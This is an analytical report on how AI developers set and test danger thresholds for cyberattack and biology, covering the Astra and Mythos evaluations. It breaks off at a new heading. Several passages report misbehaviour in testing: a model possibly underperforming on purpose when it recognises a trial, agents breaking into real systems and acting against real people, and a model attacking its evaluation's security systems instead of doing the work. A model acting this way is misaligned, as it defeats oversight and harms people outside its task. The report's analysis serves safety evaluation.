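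The result must then be scaled to reflect how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues set general public access at 1. If serving only vetted customers cut criminal use to 1% of the public level, the $300 million in the example would fall to $3 million. If publishing the model's weights doubled criminal use, the figure would rise to $600 million. The same model can therefore be above or below a limit on harm depending on who has access.

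Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Their inputs vary widely in quality.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion | Estimated from surveys of victims and spending on defence |
| The model's success rate in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | Measured, but on a practice network |
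| How the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack | For example, $80 billion for phishing and stolen accounts | Guessed, and adjusted to add up to the total |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of attack | Guessed |
| Criminal use compared with public access | 2 for published weights, and 0.001 to 0.09 for vetted customers | Guessed |

With these inputs, giving the public access to the model would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Anterola and colleagues present this figure as an illustration of the method, and it would be unwise to treat it as more than that. The measured success rate of 60% may be a poor guide to real attacks. When they instead multiplied estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack, taken from a study of ransomware, they got about 8%.

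Their sum also counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. It leaves out any help that AI gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway, so in the invented example it would come to $200 million instead of $300 million. It also doesn't subtract any losses that defenders prevent by using AI.

The estimated harm rises without a sudden jump. AI adds about $50 billion a year in harm if the model never completes the simulated attack, $56 billion if it succeeds in two of ten attempts, and $68 billion if it succeeds in six of ten. Most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. There is no jump partly because the method assumes that harm rises in proportion to the success rate. But if the method is roughly right, somebody has to choose the danger level for cyberattack by deciding how much harm people are willing to accept.

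Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion, a figure that California's Senate Bill 53 applies to a single incident, not to a year's total. By that standard, even a model that never completes the simulated attack is far over the limit, so they don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures. They would instead require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack under fixed conditions, because no model had done so before 2026.

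They set no threshold for biology. Researchers can correct mistaken estimates about cyberattacks using breach reports and other records, but there is no comparable record of sophisticated biological attacks. There have been almost no attempts, nobody has observed how often the whole process succeeds, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Specialists can offer estimates, but nobody can check them against events.

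Anterola and colleagues also found no suitable test. They looked for one that was still hard for the best models, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole process from planning to release. The available tests mostly measure knowledge, which may not be what holds an attacker back. If an attacker has an 80% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of getting the laboratory work right, the overall chance of success is 0.8%. Perfect help with planning would raise it only to 1%, but help that raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 10% would raise it to 8%. To set a threshold, researchers would need an estimate of how much AI helps with the practical stages, which they don't have.

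### Tests and margins

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Testers usually begin with benchmarks that stand in for the dangerous ability. These are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become less useful as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a well-known set of capture-the-flag challenges, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get the model to help them. This can cover more of a real attack, but it takes longer and the results depend on the specialists' skill and effort.

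Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, the buffer would last about ten months. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

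Many of the available tests are rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology probably can't guide anyone through difficult work in it, but one that answers them all might still be a poor guide. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did so well on most of the quick biology tests that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

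Ruling out an ability takes more attempts than testers usually make. If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for two models that each failed all ten attempts at the simulated attack. Establishing that from complete attempts alone would take 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a 1% success rate would take 299. The two models did get through only a third to a half of the steps on average, which is further reason to think they weren't close to succeeding.

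The opposite mistake is to count one lucky run as a crossing. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would still trigger their threshold.

### "We cannot rule it out"

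When tests don't clearly show whether a model is dangerous, the decision to add safeguards depends on the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards only after tests show the model is dangerous will not add them, but a developer that adds them unless tests show the model is safe will.

Developers have sometimes followed the second rule. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level for biology although it had no definitive evidence, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 at its own biology threshold. When OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, it was reporting that it had failed to prove safety. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) went a little further and cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

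The right rule depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, in which a developer restricts a harmless model, and let *M* be the cost of a miss, in which it fails to restrict a dangerous one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, adding safeguards is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

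If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability is above 5%.

Suppose one in ten models at some stage of progress has a dangerous ability. The table shows how three invented tests would change that probability.

| Test | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Good: flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones | 25% | 1.6% |
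| Weak: flags 50% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones | 16% | 7% |
| Worn out: flags 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones | 10% | 2% |

With the good test, three out of four alarms are false. The developer should still act on every alarm, because a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, well above 5%, and it can safely leave unflagged models alone. With the weak test, even an unflagged model has a 7% chance of being dangerous, so a clean result doesn't justify going without safeguards. The worn-out test flags nearly every model, so an alarm leaves the probability of danger at about 10%, where it started. Anthropic's quick biology tests seem to have reached roughly this condition.

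False alarms delay useful products, can lead to filters that block legitimate researchers, and may make people stop listening to warnings. A threshold set too low can itself be a false alarm. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for more testing instead.

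Missing a crossing can be much worse, especially if it can't be undone. A developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

The balance between false alarms and misses may change as models improve. Anthropic reports that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 were feasible at a reasonable cost, which made a false alarm tolerable. It expects that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards needed for much stronger models. If a false alarm meant holding back a product indefinitely and did a quarter as much harm as a miss, the probability of a crossing needed to justify raising the alarm would rise from 5% to 20%.

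### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

A model may do poorly on a test because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't do enough to bring out its best performance. For example, they may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. In the simulated network attack, models did up to 59% better when testers let them process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack on one token budget might therefore complete it on a larger one. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold without a stated budget is too permissive.

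Attackers may spend more than the testers did, build better tools or train the model further. Anthropic originally set a fixed amount of computing power for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. In 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. This is a better standard, but the company has to guess what attackers will do.

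A model that recognises a test may deliberately hide an ability. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models helped people write plans for biological work. Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next version, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed. The difference may also be noise, since the trials were small and the published results have no confidence intervals, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

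Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both make a model look less able than it is. Unless a model cheated, a high score shows it can do at least that well. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think the model couldn't have done better, and that will be harder to establish as models get better at recognising tests.

### How precise are the developers' thresholds?

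Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that METR had compared, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a group that applies risk management to AI. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

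The frameworks did especially badly on precision. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

The companies also differ on how much harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No framework gives both a figure like these and the probability of such harm that the company would accept.

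Low grades don't prove that the companies are careless, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not conduct, and assessed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. A precise threshold can be in the wrong place, but it lets outsiders check whether a model has crossed it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, so outsiders could see that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattack. The final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, similarly complains that OpenAI's framework includes almost nothing about the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

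Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has no explicit rule for unclear cases. From October 2024, the company had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold before treating it as safe. Anthropic now says it can't yet give much detail about which tests will decide a crossing. It recommends a "strong argument" that risks are under control once a model reaches a threshold. It also promises to publish regular risk reports that discuss whether it believes its models have crossed one. The chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

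The burden of proof now varies between thresholds. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems is crossed if such sabotage is "plausible", whereas the threshold for automated AI research is crossed only if Anthropic determines that its models have met it. Doubt therefore counts in favour of a crossing for sabotage but against one for AI research. An outside review is compulsory only if a model has met the AI-research threshold and the company has withheld important parts of the report from the public. Anthropic's judgement about the crossing therefore partly determines whether anyone else has to check its work, although a body of trustees can also ask for a review.

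### What a vague threshold can do

Vague thresholds have been useful inside companies. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biology threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it says its policy pushed it to develop them. Even levels that trigger no action may be useful. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision, argues that the Low and Medium levels, which the company dropped, were useful because they gave readers a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was.

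Vague thresholds have worked less well between organisations. Anthropic hoped that reaching one would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It reports that this mostly didn't happen, partly because its own uncertainty weakened its case. A company or government that doesn't want to act can always say that nobody has proved a crossing.

A rule for unclear cases would solve part of this problem. A developer could commit to adding specific safeguards once it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. It can follow this rule without knowing exactly where danger begins or putting a dollar figure on the harm. Outsiders can check whether it followed the rule if it publishes in advance which tests it will use, how hard it will try to bring out the model's abilities, and which results would count as showing that the model is below the threshold.

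The threshold premise is therefore strong enough to support precautions, even though nobody can locate the danger level exactly. It gives less support to the claim that severe harm becomes likely at a particular level. Researchers can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with real losses and improve them. In biology, the thresholds mainly mark the point at which developers can no longer show that a model is safe, and nobody yet knows how dangerous models past that point are.

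## What happened when models reached the cyberattack thresholds?

OpenAI published its current definitions of the cybersecurity thresholds in April 2025, before its models reached them, and in September 2026 it announced that a model had met the higher one. In this case, there is strong evidence that test scores translated into practical ability, but much less evidence on harm, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted the models concerned.

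### Where the developers drew the lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyberattack. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of exploits. (An exploit is a working attack built on a flaw in software.)

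A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) without human help in many critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra protections against attack. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI expects a model at the High level to make existing kinds of attack more common, while one at the Critical level might make unprecedented attacks possible, such as one person breaking into military or industrial systems. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development.

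According to Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if defenders were strong enough to keep the extra harm small. Testers can check OpenAI's definitions in a laboratory, but Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of harm.

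Anthropic never finished defining a cyber threshold. Its earlier policy listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as a concern, but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided. In February 2026 the company dropped the category, though it kept testing for the ability. Two months later it withheld a model from the public because of the model's hacking skill, although its policy did not require it to.

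| Date | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Scores 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Scores 76% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical |
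| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI concludes that it is Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI releases it with safeguards |

In late 2025, OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and one did within months. The step from High to Critical took about seven more months.

No single test covers all these dates. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag test before judging Astra because models were scoring too close to the maximum. The closest thing to a continuous trend is the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) series of estimated time horizons for cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models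 released in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new pace. Astra's results make a new pace more likely.

### Was Mythos Preview a real leap?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The IAPS policy briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the model's arrival a national security risk requiring urgent action.

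Others suspected that Mythos' abilities had been exaggerated. GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests, and no disaster followed its launch. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer on Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated what Mythos could do (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) settles part of the dispute by separating two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

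Some of the sceptics had been looking at results from tests of an early version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Both companies' models also scored so close to the maximum on several older benchmarks that the results showed little difference between them.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge, because models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Greater ability may explain only part of this rise, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search.

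Experience with curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, suggests that earlier AI tools might have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview can find. Curl's maintainers had already used several such tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw that the others had missed, while raising four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever the model reports.

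### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI announced the Critical decision in *Path to Astra* (2026) and gave most of the evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It could have failed some attempts and still earned that score, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts ends in control of the program. A model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts on every flaw would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score.

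Contamination is a bigger problem. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers were in the model's training data, and ExploitBench uses publicly documented flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test. Astra couldn't have memorized the 20 flaws from its training data, so this test is better evidence than the perfect score, even though it covers only one piece of software and a small number of flaws.

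In a third kind of test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and some standard tools. They supervised for safety but could not offer hints. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

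Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor but still failed most of the challenges. Both models did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so predicted difficulty is a poor guide to how well these models do. Astra's successes included finding new flaws in a common database system and a modern phone, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

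This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's own experts tested a browser and an operating system, and it is debatable whether two successes, with some lesser ones elsewhere, amount to "many". The two companies may simply have put different amounts of effort into their tests. OpenAI gave Astra access to the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested without internet access.

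OpenAI has withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks. This is sensible while the flaws may remain unrepaired, but it stops outsiders from checking OpenAI's strongest evidence. Still, OpenAI has a commercial reason not to call a model Critical too readily, since the label brings costly safeguards, though the label is also a kind of advertisement. The evidence leaves little doubt that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software by itself. It is less certain that Astra can do so as widely as the definition requires, and OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution.

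### From weak networks to a stronger one

Breaking one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. AISI tests the rest with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. AISI estimates that a person would take about 20 hours to complete *The Last Ones*, the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimates of harm.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, in three of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues' figure of six in ten probably comes from the stronger version. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, so the advance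 was not limited to Anthropic.

The network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against better-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations protect their computers. The hardest, *Zero Energy*, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The NCSC responded by urging organisations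 to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

The comparison with Irregular's tests illustrates how steady progress can have abrupt effects. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of separate challenges, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a long attack that requires many successes in a row, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra always did.

These results also largely answer the old objection that practice challenges are weak evidence of real hacking ability. In 2025 the evidence was scores on puzzles designed to be solvable. By December 2026 models had found unknown flaws in real products and broken into a simulated, defended network by routes its designers had not planned. That is still not the same as attacking a company whose security team fights back, but the translation premise now has much better support for cyberattack than it had a year earlier.

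### Attacks outside the laboratory

For most of 2026, the expected wave of attacks didn't appear. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, but the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

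Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. Attackers reportedly used one such program to break into the European Commission.

Both statements may be true. Attackers could be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole. The rise may also have become clear only as victims' reports came in.

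*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports NCSC findings that matter for the harm premise. According to the NCSC, these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers mostly relied on cheap open models, or on illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

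This harm, more of the same attacks at lower cost, fits OpenAI's description of its High level but not its Critical level. The attacks are therefore some evidence that High-level ability leads to harm, but almost no evidence of what criminals would do with Critical-level ability.

Harm also occurred without any attacker. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents in one of its own tests took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

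OpenAI has since tried to measure this tendency by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and checking whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions without production safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

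### What defenders gained

The same models have helped defenders a great deal. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, said AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Horne said the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month.

A count of repairs doesn't show how many flaws are left. If a product has 100 flaws and its makers use a head start to repair 70 of them, an attacker whose model can find a random 30 of the original 100 would still have about nine open flaws to use, and one may be enough for an attack. But attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes a head start much more useful. Curl is an encouraging case because earlier tools seem to have already found nearly everything that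 Mythos Preview could find, though a stronger model might find more.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Epoch AI expects that wide access to Mythos-level ability would force organisations to install patches much faster, because attackers could turn a known flaw into a working exploit sooner.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more for now. Martin reports his view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker can run an agent on someone else's network and accept that it will break things, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network. This seems a sound reason to expect attackers to benefit sooner, but it is weaker evidence about which side will gain more over several years, once defenders have learned to trust their tools.

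Restricting a model also slows defenders down. Defenders demonstrate that flaws are exploitable to decide what to repair first. Astra completes 2.4% of tasks of this kind with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company accepts that its limits will prevent some legitimate security work.

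### Is the lack of a catastrophe reassuring?

By early December 2026, three months after Astra's release, no cyber catastrophe had followed. Because such events are rare, three months without one is weak evidence that the threshold was a false alarm.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Critical-level ability in anyone's hands would cause a catastrophe every two years on average or every 50 years. Three months without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the two-year rate only from 50% to 47%. If restrictions kept attackers' use of the ability to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be, that confidence should fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

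If the restrictions prevented any harm, that counts against the continuation premise, not the harm premise. Testing the harm premise would require attackers to have Critical-level ability, and no such test has happened yet. It is also unknown whether Astra has reached the kind of threshold Google DeepMind uses, which depends on the harm itself.

Losses short of a catastrophe would also be hard to detect. Even the extra harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated from public access to Mythos Preview is small compared with the uncertainty about existing cybercrime losses. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses from about 860,000 complaints in 2024, but victims report only a fraction of the total.

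A better test will come when attackers can get similar ability without going through OpenAI or Anthropic. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed *The Last Ones* in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do it. AISI estimated from its own tests that the best open-weight model in June was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months. If that lag holds, open-weight models will match Astra's September abilities between January and April 2027, so defenders have until then to repair what they can.

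## Does reaching a biology threshold mean real danger?

A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, which helps explain why scores on hacking tests translated into practical ability so quickly. Biology is a harder case for the translation premise because someone has to grow and handle living material in a laboratory. A model may answer virology questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

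### The two levels

Every large developer defines the lower level in much the same way. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. OpenAI calls this level High, and Anthropic calls its version CB-1.

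Developers leave "significantly" undefined, and they also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy in 2025 used the online resources available in 2023. Amazon and Meta use whatever is public at the time, so small gains can add up unnoticed.

The higher level concerns novel weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can make a dangerous agent without human help. Anthropic's version, CB-2, originally covered significant help to attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, that could lead to results far worse than COVID-19.

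Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic accepted that "many models already" met this wording if it was read literally. The company said a literal reading missed the risk it was worried about, and then changed the wording. Under the new version, recorded in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the new wording may well describe what the company meant all along. But helping a team is much easier than replacing its best expert, so a model could meet the old wording and fall well short of the new one.

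### What an attacker needs besides knowledge

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic. They face three technical barriers: identifying a suitable virus, acquiring the laboratory skill to make it, and planning an attack without getting caught. They also need the intent and the resources. Even a successful release may not cause an epidemic, and Righetti's central guess is that about one in five would.

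Models mainly supply information, but attackers also face physical barriers and need tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words. An example is knowing how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Anterola and colleagues think that these barriers still hold attackers back but are weakening, as AI systems begin to design biological molecules and to guide or run laboratory equipment. They also warn against assuming that every barrier has only one way past it. If an attacker has three independent ways past a barrier, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance of getting past is about 14%.

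Righetti estimates the risk if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The range around the 1.0% is 0.15% to 13%, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. The ten-point increase is more useful because a laboratory trial can look for it.

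### What the developers declared

| Date | Model | Level | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Lower | Anthropic could not rule it out and added safeguards |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Lower | OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Higher | Anthropic found it "less clear" that it could rule this out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Higher | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
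| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Anthropic treated the model as having reached it |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Higher | Not reached |

The September 2026 entry, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was not a new crossing. Anthropic had treated its strongest models the same way since Opus 4, including Claude Opus 5. In each case it did so as a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

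In 2026, the main open question was whether models had reached the higher level. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not, but thought that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company therefore releases its strongest models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against high-risk work in biology.

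An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, examined how Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a sound sense of its own reliability. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the higher level more recent than one from May, several models earlier.

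The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher level, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. MCNAIR's findings give some support to this doubt. When experts say that a model's ideas are not good enough, they describe what that model lacks but don't provide a trend to extend to the next one, so a jump might not be visible until a model has already made it.

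### Tests that models pass

Models overtook most experts on written tests some time ago. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of virology experiments. Anterola and colleagues report that expert virologists score about 22% on it. GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, GPT-5 about 41% in 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026.

Agents also do well on practical work that can be done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In a follow-up, a real robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA.

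Users gain some of this ability from models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. If models helped novices as much in the laboratory, reaching the lower threshold would mean real danger.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

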